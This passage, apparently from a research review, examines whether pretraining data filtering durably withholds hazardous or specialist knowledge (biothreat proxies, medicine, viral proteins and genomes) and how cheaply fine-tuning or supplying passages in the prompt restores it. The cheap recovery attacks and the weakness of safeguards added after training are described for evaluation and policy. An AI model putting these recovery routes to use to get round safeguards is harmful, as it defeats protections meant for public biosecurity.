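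With the strong filter, the headroom is 13 points on the whole multiple-choice test, 8.5 points on the questions that are hard to guess, and 12 points in the completion format. The filtered model scores at chance in the completion format, so nearly all of the unfiltered model's ability there depends on the removed text.

Of the 1,273 questions, 405 counted as guessable, meaning that three other language models all picked the right answer without seeing the question. Filtering produced a gap of 24 points on these questions, the widest in the table, even though answering them seems to require no knowledge of the subject. A model trained on more text about a subject is presumably better at spotting which of the four answers sound wrong. Guessable questions therefore raise both the scores and the estimate of headroom.

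The filtered models might also have done badly because the filter had removed examples of exam questions. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after taking out any that touched on the subject. Both gained about two points on the questions that are hard to guess, so this attempt at elicitation did not change the gap between them or the headroom. The filtering did little harm elsewhere. The average on four general tests was 56.1% for the unfiltered model, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one.

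The unfiltered model's score is not a limit either. O'Brien and colleagues stopped extending its training once it passed 50% on the full test, to save the rest of their budget for filtering. OLMo 2 7B, an open model of similar size with far more training, scored 58.3% on the questions that are hard to guess, 15 points above the unfiltered model. The gap may come partly from more text on the subject and partly from more training overall, and the comparison can't separate the two.

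In *Enhancing Model Safety Through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text on a wider set of hazards, using a classifier to find documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi and Radford cite this work and the 6.9-billion-parameter experiment as evidence that document filtering strongly suppresses such knowledge. Having both experiments makes it less likely that the result depends on one particular filter. Some developers of large deployed models also filter hazardous text out of pretraining, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

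### Does further training bring the subject back?

If a filtered model lacks only the text on the withheld subject, training it on that text should close the gap. The recovery cost is the data, computation or money needed to do so. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on text about the withheld subject for two passes, totaling 305 million tokens. They fine-tuned each model four times, twice adjusting all the parameters and twice adjusting only a small added set, and averaged the results.

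They describe the filtered models as resistant for the whole of this training. Filtering held up more than ten times as long as safeguards that used extra training to suppress the subject in models that had already learned it. This doesn't mean the filtered models recovered nothing, and the researchers plot the scores as curves without stating where those models finished. Later papers emphasize different sides of the result. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, cite it as a case of filtering that stays effective under extensive fine-tuning. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, cite it when they warn that filtered models should partly recover if an attacker has much more data or computation. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* says that filtering in language models takes orders of magnitude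 more fine-tuning computation to undo, which implies that it can be undone.

All three descriptions fit a slow and incomplete recovery. None of them shows that the filtered models reached the unfiltered model's score within 305 million tokens, or that they would have fallen short with more. That amount was small compared with what the strong filter removed, which was about 47 billion tokens if the flagged documents were of average length, though many of these had little to do with the subject. Even if a filtered model matched the unfiltered model's original score, it might still be behind what the unfiltered model could reach if an attacker fine-tuned it on the same text.

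Each run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run the attack could continue it for a few thousand more steps at very little cost. They expect good text to be harder to get than the computation. The WMDP paper reports spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, which cover only harmless proxy material.

The result was clearer when the researchers fine-tuned the models on unrelated text from Wikipedia. The filtered models' proxy scores did not change, while the safeguards added after training quickly stopped working. A model cannot learn the withheld subject from unrelated articles, so if its score rises after such training, it already had the knowledge. Evaluators can use this as an easy way to tell some elicitation gaps from headroom, at least where a safeguard hides the knowledge.

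### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

Someone who can't retrain a model can still put the missing information in its prompt. For the open-book check described earlier, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. With the abstract in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

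This makes it harder for evaluators to separate headroom from elicitation. Headroom is measured from the best score the present model can reach, and a model with a search tool may be able to find many of the facts it never learned. The more of the withheld subject it can look up, the less retraining can add. An evaluator who tests the model without search will therefore attribute to training data a gain that users could already get with a tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that when the information is this easy to find, people could search for it themselves, so the model adds little.

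Looking things up is a limited substitute for training. The test gave the model the right passage, whereas a real user has to know what to search for. But lookup can also be combined with training, and none of the defences the researchers tried, including filters combined with safeguards added later, stopped an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage with the questions.

### Withholding medicine at six model sizes

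Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data of much smaller models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and also studied how fine-grained the filter should be. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens. Filtering out whole documents therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and leaves many medical fragments in the remaining documents.

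Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from occasional phrases quoted in English documents. They therefore tried two ways of filtering single tokens. Neither trained the model to predict medical tokens, but the milder version left them in the text for the model to read, while the stronger version replaced each one with a placeholder.

The researchers asked the 1.8-billion-parameter models common health questions and had another model judge the answers. The models trained with token filtering answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One filtered model attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Document filtering did less damage, and none of the filters changed performance on general instructions much.

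### How to read a 7000-fold slowdown

The best-known figure from this work is that token filtering caused a "7000× compute slowdown" in medicine. It comes from comparing loss on medical text. First, the researchers train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot their medical loss against the computation used to train them. On logarithmic scales the points lie close to a straight line. They then take a filtered model, which used computation C and reached some medical loss L, and find the point on the line where an unfiltered model would have the same loss. If that model would need only computation C₀, then

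slowdown = C ÷ C₀

For the largest model, this was over 7000 with the stronger token filter and about 30 with document filtering.

These slowdowns can be converted into model sizes because the models had compute-optimal training, in which the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grows roughly with the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7000 corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the main series, which spans a factor of only about 890 in computation. The 7000 figure therefore seems to depend on extending the line past the data, and its exact value is less reliable than the figure for document filtering.

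A huge slowdown can also correspond to a moderate difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as computation rises, often as a power law with a small exponent. With an exponent of 0.05, chosen for illustration, a 7000-fold slowdown means that the filtered model's loss is 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown means that it is 19% higher. The slowdown is useful for comparing models of different sizes, but the losses themselves are a better measure of headroom in loss.

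The slowdown means that filtering made the original training 7000 times less efficient at teaching medicine. Teaching the finished model medicine afterward takes far less than 7000 times its original training computation.

### Why the gap grows with model size

The slowdown rose with every increase in model size. Rathi and Radford found that medical loss falls more slowly with added computation when the filter has removed medical text. Write the two trends as

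unfiltered: L = a / C^α

filtered: L = b / C^β

where β is smaller than α. Setting the losses equal and solving for the slowdown gives

slowdown = (b/a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

The exponent on C is positive, so the slowdown grows without limit as long as the two trends continue. For example, if β were half of α, a hundredfold increase in computation would multiply the slowdown by ten.

Roland and colleagues suggest that the trends differ because most of what a small model learns from any text is general language, which other subjects teach just as well. In one of their tests, a model with 26 million parameters trained on children's stories, but none about deadlines, predicted deadline stories as well as an unfiltered model did 65% of the way through its training. Larger models have already learned the general patterns, so more of their further improvement in a subject comes from things that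 only text on that subject can teach. Dai and Zheng's theory of common and rare skills also predicts that a bigger model loses more when a subject's text is missing, because it has room for more of the rare skills that text teaches.

Roland and colleagues tested this on more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In their tests at 800 million parameters, each subject made up only about 0.25% of the training tokens, much closer to a scarce subject's share than the shares used in most mixing experiments. They then trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters with the last three subjects removed. Before removal, all four again made up about 1% of the training data combined. Larger models fell further behind their unfiltered counterparts on the three removed subjects, but stayed about level on virology and general text. The team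 made only one training run at each of the two largest sizes, and measured only loss.

Because the gap grows with model size, an evaluator who measures it in a small model and assumes that a large one has the same gap will probably underestimate the large model's headroom. This growth also counts against the additive mixing law, under which the difference in loss between two mixtures is the same at every model size. However, Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a subject from the few samples that slip through a filter, which would shrink the gap again.

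### What restoring medicine cost

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their filtered models on medical research papers until every one predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. They mainly compare how much fine-tuning this took with how much was needed after unlearning, which is further training that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with the stronger token filter needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as a model that had gone through unlearning, but one trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. Larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a proportion of their pretraining.

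Glarou and Jaggi give absolute figures for a similar set of models. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then counted how many tokens of medical papers each filtered model had to train on to match its unfiltered counterpart's loss on such papers. They also tried their own method, DETER, which I will call suppression. At intervals throughout pretraining, it takes a single training step on medical text in the direction that makes the model worse at predicting it.

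| Millions of tokens to match the unfiltered model | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

In the top row, a model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens after document filtering, about as much text as a novel, to make up for missing a fifth of its training text. Taken at face value, this would mean that filtering is nearly useless and that a model could gain the available headroom in medicine with very little extra text.

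The filtered models had not recovered their medical knowledge, though. Glarou and Jaggi also measured the models' loss on the correct answers to medical exam questions. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model's loss was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning, and 1.54 higher once fine-tuning had brought the two level on medical papers.

A likely reason is that the unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages and few research papers. A filtered model can therefore improve a lot on papers by learning their style, such as their layout and stock phrases, without learning their content. Roland and colleagues guarded against this by keeping research papers on other subjects in every model's training, in the same format as the withheld ones. When they fine-tuned on about half a million tokens of each missing subject, larger models recovered less of the gap, as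 one would expect if the same amount of text had to replace more lost knowledge in a larger model.

Estimates of how much training it takes to recover a removed subject may therefore be far too low if they rely on loss on one kind of document. They are most useful for comparing models given the same test. Rathi and Radford also argue, from experiments on when to start filtering, that a developer could restore a withheld subject fairly efficiently without training from scratch, while an outsider would still need substantial resources to do so. They did not estimate how much either would need.

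### Training history changes how fast a model learns

The document-filtered model and the suppressed model had the same architecture, used the same filtered text for ordinary training, and were almost equally good at predicting general text. The only difference was that the suppressed model also took an occasional training step against medical text, which added about 2% to the computation. Yet at about a billion parameters, the suppressed model needed 20 times as many tokens to reach the same loss on medical papers.

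The suppressed model started with a much higher loss on medical papers, but that can't fully explain why it needed more fine-tuning to catch up. The unlearned model of the same size also started with a much higher loss than the filtered one, and it caught up after only 0.15 million tokens. Suppression during pretraining seems to make medicine harder for the model to learn, whereas fine-tuning quickly removes the effect of unlearning at the end. Glarou and Jaggi don't know the mechanism, and they pretrained each model only once. Even the suppressed model needed just 0.01% as many tokens to catch up as it had seen in pretraining.

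An evaluator can't predict how quickly a model will learn a subject from the subject's share of the training data alone. Suppose a tester gives two models the same small amount of new text to see whether they can still improve, and only one does. The other might have reached the limit of what its size allows, or its earlier training might be slowing its learning without lowering the score it could eventually reach. On the medical exam questions, for example, the suppressed model still did worse than the document-filtered model after 16 million tokens, though it had caught up with the token-filtered one. Even this longer run doesn't show where any of them would stop improving.

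### Filters that remove too much or too little

All these gaps depend on what the filter removed. A filter that also removes related subjects makes the headroom look too large, because the unfiltered model's advantage includes what it learned from the related text. Glarou and Jaggi set their filter to catch 99% of medical documents, so more than half of the documents it removed were not medical. At about a billion parameters, the filtered model's loss on answers to biology questions rose by 0.44, about a third of the rise for medical questions. Some of the removed biology text probably helped the unfiltered model with medicine, so a developer who added back only medical text would not recover the whole gap.

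Text that the filter misses has the opposite effect. Roland and colleagues tried filtering when only half of the training data had labels, so about half of the text on each withheld subject stayed in. These models predicted those subjects as well as the unfiltered model had 85% of the way through its training. The second half of the text was therefore worth only the last 15% of the unfiltered model's training, at least in loss. This suggests that returns diminish quickly even when a subject makes up a very small share of the training data. A filter that misses text can also make a subject seem to have little headroom when the filtered model learned it from the text that was left.

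Rathi and Radford found the same sensitivity when they randomly flipped some of their token labels. The first few errors harmed the filtering most, and further errors mattered less and less. Even their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, so the true value of the medical text may be higher than the gap they measured. Stricter filters reduced the problem but made the models somewhat worse in other subjects.

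### What the tests leave out

Multiple-choice scores can mislead because questions are guessable, but also because of how fine-tuning affects the models. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on false documents about the withheld subject, expecting scores to fall further, but the scores often rose. They suspect that seeing the right vocabulary helped the models answer the questions through shortcuts, even though the documents' claims were wrong. Part of any gain from true documents may therefore also have little to do with knowledge. An evaluator could fine-tune one copy of a model on real text and another on corrupted text in the same style, and count only the difference between their scores as learning.

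Filtering hardly works for some skills. O'Brien and colleagues examined a model with 1.7 billion parameters that other researchers had trained on data without toxic and harmful text. Compared with its unfiltered counterpart, the model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. Their explanation is that filtering can withhold precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not a general tendency that a model can pick up almost anywhere. By the same reasoning, a hazardous skill that a model can build from common material, such as ordinary programming, might show very little headroom in a data ablation.

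A small gap can also mean that the unfiltered model is too weak for the task, as with the rare facts in Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment. Rathi and Radford could calculate the slowdown even for models too weak for the medical exams, because it is based on loss. But the slowdown doesn't show whether a larger model could use the text to do difficult work.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns practical skill. The proxy questions on biological threats test factual knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues note that real risk may depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images and using tools. Roland and colleagues measured only prediction error. The free-response test in medicine came closest to real use, but it used questions that members of the public commonly search for. A nine-point difference in factual recall could mean a much larger difference in practical work if the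 work fails whenever one of many necessary facts is missing, or no difference if neither model has the judgement or persistence to finish the job.

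## Do biological sequence models regain what was withheld?

Biological sequence models learn from proteins and genomes instead of human writing. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds, and a genome is a much longer chain of DNA's four nucleotides. Protein models usually train by predicting hidden amino acids. Genome models such as Evo 2 predict the next nucleotide, much as a language model predicts the next token. Both kinds of model can then rate mutations. Natural selection removes most changes that break a protein, so a mutation is probably harmful if the model gives the mutated sequence a much lower probability than the original.

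Skill with viral proteins could help someone design a vaccine or a more dangerous virus, so some developers withhold viral data from models they release openly. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a model trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Evo 2 predicted those genomes poorly. Its ratings of mutations in human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and when testers tried to make it generate human viral proteins, the output was effectively random. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the developer of ESM3, a protein model, trained the open version without data related to viruses and without some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins.

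These low scores don't show how much the missing data would have added, because Evo 2 has no counterpart of the same size and design trained for equally long with the viral data included. Nobody outside the company or institute that built a model is likely to have such a counterpart.

### Protein models with unfiltered twins

For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained their own filtered and unfiltered models. They used the design of ESM-2, an older and widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained each model on about 315 billion tokens. At every size, one model trained on the full collection of 49.5 million protein sequences and others trained on filtered versions of it. Every sequence is labeled with the organism it came from, so these filters should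 be much more accurate than the keyword searches and classifiers that researchers use on ordinary text.

Each filter removed everything the narrower ones did and more. The narrowest removed virus families that infect humans, the next removed all virus families that infect eukaryotes, and the third removed all viruses. The widest also removed proteins from other organisms that closely resemble viral proteins.

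Maiwald and colleagues then tested the models in three ways. They measured loss on 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins that no model had trained on. They compared the models' ratings of mutations with laboratory results from 31 experiments on viral proteins and 186 on others, using rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. They also tested whether they could predict from the models' internal signals which distant parts of a protein chain touch in the folded protein.

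The losses are in nats, the unit used when probabilities are measured with natural logarithms. A model that assigned equal probability to all 20 amino acids would have a loss of about 3 nats. A model whose loss is 0.1 nats lower than another's assigns the correct amino acid about 1.1 times as much probability, on geometric average.

| What the filter removed | Share of training entries | Extra loss on viral proteins, 650M parameters |
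|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 0.11% | 0.102 nats |
| All viruses | 0.88% | 0.125 nats |
| All viruses and similar proteins | 4.8% | 0.161 nats |

The widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but made the gap only 1.6 times as large. None of the filters did much harm elsewhere. With all viruses removed, the loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's at every size.

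The filters differ in what they remove as well as in how much, so the table shouldn't be read as a curve of headroom against training share with very steep diminishing returns. More than 80% of the entries behind the widest filter are not viral, and training on proteins from other organisms should improve a model's knowledge of viruses less than training on viral ones. The narrowest filter also removes the sequences that mattered most. A fairer dose-response test would remove random fractions of the same viral data.

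### Most of the gap comes from one virus family

Training the 3-billion-parameter model without viruses raised its loss, and retroviruses (the family that includes HIV) accounted for about 77.5% of the total rise among families with at least 20 test sequences. They made up only about 3% of the viral sequences that the filter removed. Their larger share of the test set's viral sequences, 18%, explains part of this difference but is still far below their share of the rise in loss.

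Mutation ratings had the same pattern. The average correlation fell by 0.124 across all 31 viral experiments. It fell by 0.342 in the six retrovirus experiments, and retroviruses were the only family where the researchers could be confident of any fall. The correlation hardly changed in two other families, which had 14 experiments between them.

Retroviruses were also the family that the unfiltered model predicted best, with a loss of 1.05 nats, compared with 1.64 for the next best. The better the unfiltered model predicted a family, the further behind the filtered model tended to fall. As in Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment, a small gap may only mean that the unfiltered model performed poorly to begin with.

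The average gap is a poor estimate of headroom for any particular family. It is much too low for retroviruses and too high for most other families.

### Larger models lose more

| Parameters | Extra loss, all viruses removed (nats) | Extra loss, similar proteins removed too (nats) | Change in correlation on viral mutations, all viruses removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
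| 35 million | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 150 million | 0.07 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| 650 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| 3 billion | 0.17 | 0.26 | −0.12 |

An evaluator who ran this experiment only at 35 million parameters would have concluded that adding the withheld data would barely improve the model. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows with size, as it did in the language models studied by Rathi and Radford and by Roland and colleagues. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 with viruses in the training data and by 0.071 without them. The filtered models thus achieved 36% of the unfiltered models' gain from scale, with a wide 95% interval of 13% to 60%. On non-viral mutations, they achieved 99%.

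So a good part of a larger model's skill at predicting the effects of viral mutations comes from training on proteins in general. How much carries over seems to depend on the kind of prediction. In the two largest models, filtering hurt predictions of a mutated viral protein's stability less than predictions of its function. One possible reason is that much the same physics governs folding in every protein, while a viral protein's function may have no close parallel elsewhere.

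Similar proteins from other organisms also matter more as models grow. Removing them as well as the viruses widened the gap by about half at 3 billion parameters, but made no measurable difference in the two smallest models.

The gap also grew during training. With the widest filter and 650 million parameters, it rose from 0.058 nats after 25,000 training steps to 0.147 after 150,000, when the run ended. These figures come from a different set of test sequences. The original ESM-2 trained for 500,000 steps, so the gap after full training is probably wider. A short trial would therefore underestimate headroom, as would a small one.

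Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter. Their significance tests account for variation between proteins but not between training runs, so the exact differences between sizes are uncertain. The overall trend is unlikely to be due to chance, however, because the rise is steady across five sizes.

### Recovery for less than $80

The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld viral sequences for up to 1.3 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the number used in pretraining. At every model size, average performance returned to the level of the matching unfiltered model. Restoring the largest model's loss was the most expensive case, taking 12 to 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor, or $47 to $79 at the rental price they assumed. Restoring the same model's mutation ratings cost less than $25.

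The cost increased with model size. For the group of viruses that took longest to recover, it was about $1 at 150 million parameters and $15 at 650 million. Larger models improved more per token of fine-tuning, but they started so far behind their twins that they needed more tokens overall. Rathi and Radford found the reverse in medicine, where larger models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their pretraining. The two results may be partly compatible. Rathi and Radford's larger models had more pretraining tokens than their smaller ones, which lowers the proportion, while the protein models all had the same number of pretraining tokens.

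The protein models also recovered more fully than the filtered medical models, which caught up on research papers but not on exam answers. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest protein models further on laboratory measurements, the recovered model scored within 0.001 of its unfiltered counterpart on viral mutations it had not seen, while the model never given the viral data scored 0.063 lower. The averages include a few incomplete recoveries, with some individual experiments still lagging by as much as 0.136.

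On one test, the fine-tuned models outperformed their counterparts trained on unfiltered data. At 650 million parameters, the fine-tuned model's precision at finding distant contacts in viral proteins was 1.87 percentage points higher. The ordinary share of viral data had therefore left some room for improvement, at least on this task. However, fine-tuning on viruses alone made the models slightly worse at predicting other proteins.

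The $80 covers computing but not the cost of finding and preparing the sequences. Maiwald and colleagues consider this omission reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant data is public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly concludes that filtering slows or deters misusers of an open-weight model but does not block them when the data is public.

### Fine-tuning Evo 2 without a twin

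Two earlier studies gave the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 some of the data that its developers had withheld. Brixi and colleagues had warned that further training might get around the exclusion, and both studies found gains. Neither could say how much of the lost skill came back, because that requires

fraction regained = (score after − score before) ÷ (twin's score − score before)

and the twin does not exist.

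*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and found that fine-tuning raised Evo 2's average correlation on mutations in human viruses from 0.034 to 0.164, using about 29 hours of processor time. Fine-tuning therefore recovered 78% of what filtering removed if an unfiltered Evo 2 would have scored 0.2, but 28% if it would have scored 0.5. The paper compares the result with ESM 2, which scores about the same and was trained on viruses. But ESM 2 reads proteins instead of DNA, has a different design and is weak on viruses for a protein model, so matching its score is weak evidence of what Evo 2 could have achieved without filtering.

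Wei and colleagues also tried to predict mutation effects from Evo 2's internal signals, without changing the model. They fitted a simple linear formula, called a probe, to a small sample of laboratory results. The probe reached a correlation of 0.159 on the remaining mutations, and fine-tuning the model on viral genomes first hardly improved this. At first sight, nearly all the gain from fine-tuning was an elicitation gap, and the headroom was close to zero.

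However, the probe learned from viral measurements, so part of its score comes from new knowledge. The researchers ran the same procedure on Llama, a language model not trained on DNA sequences, and Evo 2 scored 53% higher. By that comparison, about two thirds of Evo 2's 0.159 can be achieved without knowledge of genomes, and only the remaining third is good evidence of skill that the filter failed to remove. The comparison with ESM 2 was also uneven because ESM 2 did not get its own probe.

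In the protein experiments, fine-tuning the largest filtered model on measurements from non-viral proteins raised its correlation on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, and when both models were fine-tuned, the gap between them shrank by only about a fifth. An evaluator who doesn't also fine-tune the unfiltered model can easily mistake a general improvement for the return of a withheld skill.

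Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned one copy of Evo 2 on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans and a control copy on viruses that infect bacteria. They measured perplexity, which is 4 for a model that gives the four nucleotides equal probability. On 12 human viruses that neither copy had trained on, median perplexity was 3.83 before fine-tuning, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 for the copy trained on human viruses. With so few test genomes, the difference between the two copies was not statistically significant. On the 110 training genomes, perplexity fell from 3.84 to 2.16, so most of what the model learned was specific to those genomes.

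They also tested whether the models could pick out mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies. None of the models had trained on that virus. The copy fine-tuned on human viruses ranked an escape mutation above another mutation 59% of the time, while the original and the control did no better than chance. EVEscape, an existing tool built for this task, scored 80%. The gain is evidence of some transfer to an unseen virus, but it would not give anyone an ability they lacked.

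None of these scores measures harm. Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet translates a change in loss or correlation into biological risk, and Wei and colleagues say that Evo 2's abilities after fine-tuning are still too limited to exploit easily. But a low average score is not fully reassuring, because misuse tolerates failure better than medicine does, as Black and colleagues point out. A model that is usually wrong but occasionally produces something workable could be a greater concern than its perplexity suggests. Black and colleagues tested only prediction, not the design of new sequences.

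### Would controls on data work better?

If removing data from one model is so easy to reverse, a government might instead restrict access to the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of control for newly created data on pathogens. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. At the highest levels, approved researchers would work with the data inside secure computing environments instead of downloading it. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that data gives models abilities closely related to what the data contains, and say that their proposal would need revision if models can generalise well enough from other data.

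The protein experiments mostly support that assumption. When a filter removed only some virus families, a 650-million-parameter model got worse at those families and stayed about the same on the rest. Maiwald and colleagues find this encouraging for data controls, since a model without access to a family's sequences did not simply work them out from other viruses. The two papers share some authors, so their agreement is not entirely independent. The result also means that controls on a few families would do little to limit skill with others.

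Transfer also depends on how closely viruses are related. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on the other species in an unseen species' genus (a group of closely related species). The model's perplexity on the unseen species quickly fell to its level on harmless DNA from its original training. When they held out a whole genus, perplexity fell by about 20% in one virus family and did not fall significantly in another. Restricting data on a single species would therefore achieve little if data on its close relatives stayed open.

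However, the experiments withheld and restored existing sequences, while the proposed policy covers only data that scientists have yet to produce. Its strictest levels are mainly for functional data, which measure what a virus or its variants do. Bloomfield and colleagues expect such data to matter most because the route from a genome to an outcome such as transmissibility is so complex, but they acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. The protein experiments also showed a gain from non-viral measurements, so unrestricted functional data can improve predictions about viruses. That gain was smaller on viral experiments unrelated to the fine-tuning data, closing 33% of the gap to the original unfiltered model instead of 63%.

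Restricted data would also make headroom harder for outsiders to estimate. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) warns that datasets held privately or by states create uncertainty about capability that outsiders cannot easily evaluate. An evaluator with access could train matched models with and without a sample of the functional data. Bloomfield and colleagues call for systematic tests of this kind before regulators decide which data belongs at which level.

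## Does scarce material help more when added during pretraining?

How much it matters when a developer adds scarce material seems to vary by subject. Fine-tuning that cost less than $80 brought protein models trained without viral data level with otherwise identical models that had trained on it from the start. Filtered medical models caught up on research papers but not on exam answers. Where timing hardly matters, an evaluator can estimate headroom by fine-tuning the present model on the scarce material. If models learn more from material they see early, fine-tuning shows roughly what someone with a copy of the weights could gain, but it underestimates what the developer could gain by changing the mixture for its next model.

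### The same text, early or late

In March 2026, researchers at a data-curation company published a test of what they call specialised pretraining. They collected about 300 million tokens each of chemistry, mathematical proofs and music. Much of the music was tunes written in a letter notation. They trained models with one billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. In each run, one subject made up 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the tokens, and general text made up the rest.

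The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same 300 million tokens, repeating them until held-out loss in the subject stopped falling. A model with a share of 0% was therefore first trained on the subject during fine-tuning, while one with a share of 5% had already made about 33 passes over the subject's material.

| Effect of early inclusion | Music | Proofs | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
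| Reduction in loss after fine-tuning | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Saving in pretraining tokens | 1.75-fold | 1.56-fold | 1.40-fold |
| Gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed | 81% | 133% | 23% |

A 1.75-fold saving means that the model with music in its pretraining data needed about 114 billion pretraining tokens to reach the loss that the general model reached with 200 billion. The larger model in the last row trained on 200 billion tokens of general text before fine-tuning. On proofs, the small model that saw proofs during pretraining beat this larger model.

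Judging by the tokens saved, even reductions of 1% or 2% would otherwise take a good deal of computation to achieve. After 200 billion tokens, early inclusion also raised accuracy on multiple-choice tests by up to 6 percentage points in maths and up to 4 in music theory. It helped in most comparisons but not all, and each score is the best from several fine-tuning runs, so chance may account for part of the gains.

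Loss on general text hardly changed when specialist text made up as much as 5% of the mixture, but it rose noticeably at 10%. After fine-tuning, the models pretrained with specialist text forgot less of their general knowledge than the others because they needed less adjustment.

The models that saw the subject's text during pretraining made many more passes over it in total than the others did. The others could not match that number by repeating the text in fine-tuning, because their held-out loss began to rise. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn more from a fixed stock of text when the text is included in pretraining, but not that a single token helps more early than late.

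### Why poorly represented subjects gained more

To test the effect of existing coverage, the researchers trained small models to translate English into Japanese and varied how much ordinary Japanese text the models saw in pretraining. They compared adding translated sentences early with saving them for fine-tuning. Adding them early cut the loss by about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the ordinary text, and by about 5% when it made up 0.1%. A model that already knows some Japanese has little left to learn in fine-tuning, while one that knows almost none has to learn both the language and the task from a small set of examples.

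Fine-tuning tests therefore tend to be least accurate in the subjects where evaluators most need them, because that is where they most underestimate the gain from adding material during pretraining. Evaluators can't easily tell how large the underestimate is. Five standard measures of text similarity all predicted the gain in the Japanese experiment, but they ranked music, proofs and chemistry differently, and one almost reversed the correct order. Only the general model's loss after fine-tuning ranked the three subjects correctly, and with so few subjects that could be luck.

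Adding scarce data early also mattered more in larger models. In music, the gap between the two approaches widened as model size increased from 300 million to 3 billion parameters.

### Why mixing delays overfitting

In fine-tuning, held-out loss began to rise after about five passes. In pretraining, the same text could be repeated tens of times without this rise. The researchers' explanation is that in fine-tuning, every batch comes from the same small collection, so training keeps pulling the model towards the details of those documents. In pretraining, the specialist text is a small part of each batch, and the general text around it counteracts changes that only help the model recite particular documents.

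The benefit lasted into fine-tuning, where the model that had already made 33 passes over the music overfitted less than the model seeing it for the first time. Replay, which mixes general text into fine-tuning, slowed the overfitting but did not close the gap. It is unclear why adding the music during pretraining has an effect that replay lacks.

Early mixing can stop helping when the collection is small and pretraining is long. The researchers cut the music to 30 million and then 3 million tokens. With 40 billion tokens of pretraining, early mixing still helped at every size. With 120 billion or more, it still helped with the full collection, but it helped less with the smaller ones and sometimes hurt. The cause was repetition. Even if music makes up only 0.1% of 200 billion training tokens, the model sees a 3-million-token collection 67 times.

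For the 30-million-token music collection, it worked better to train on general text for 180 billion tokens and then add music at 1% for the last 20 billion, which makes about seven passes over the collection. With only 3 million tokens of music, the same schedule makes 67 passes, and the model again overfitted badly.

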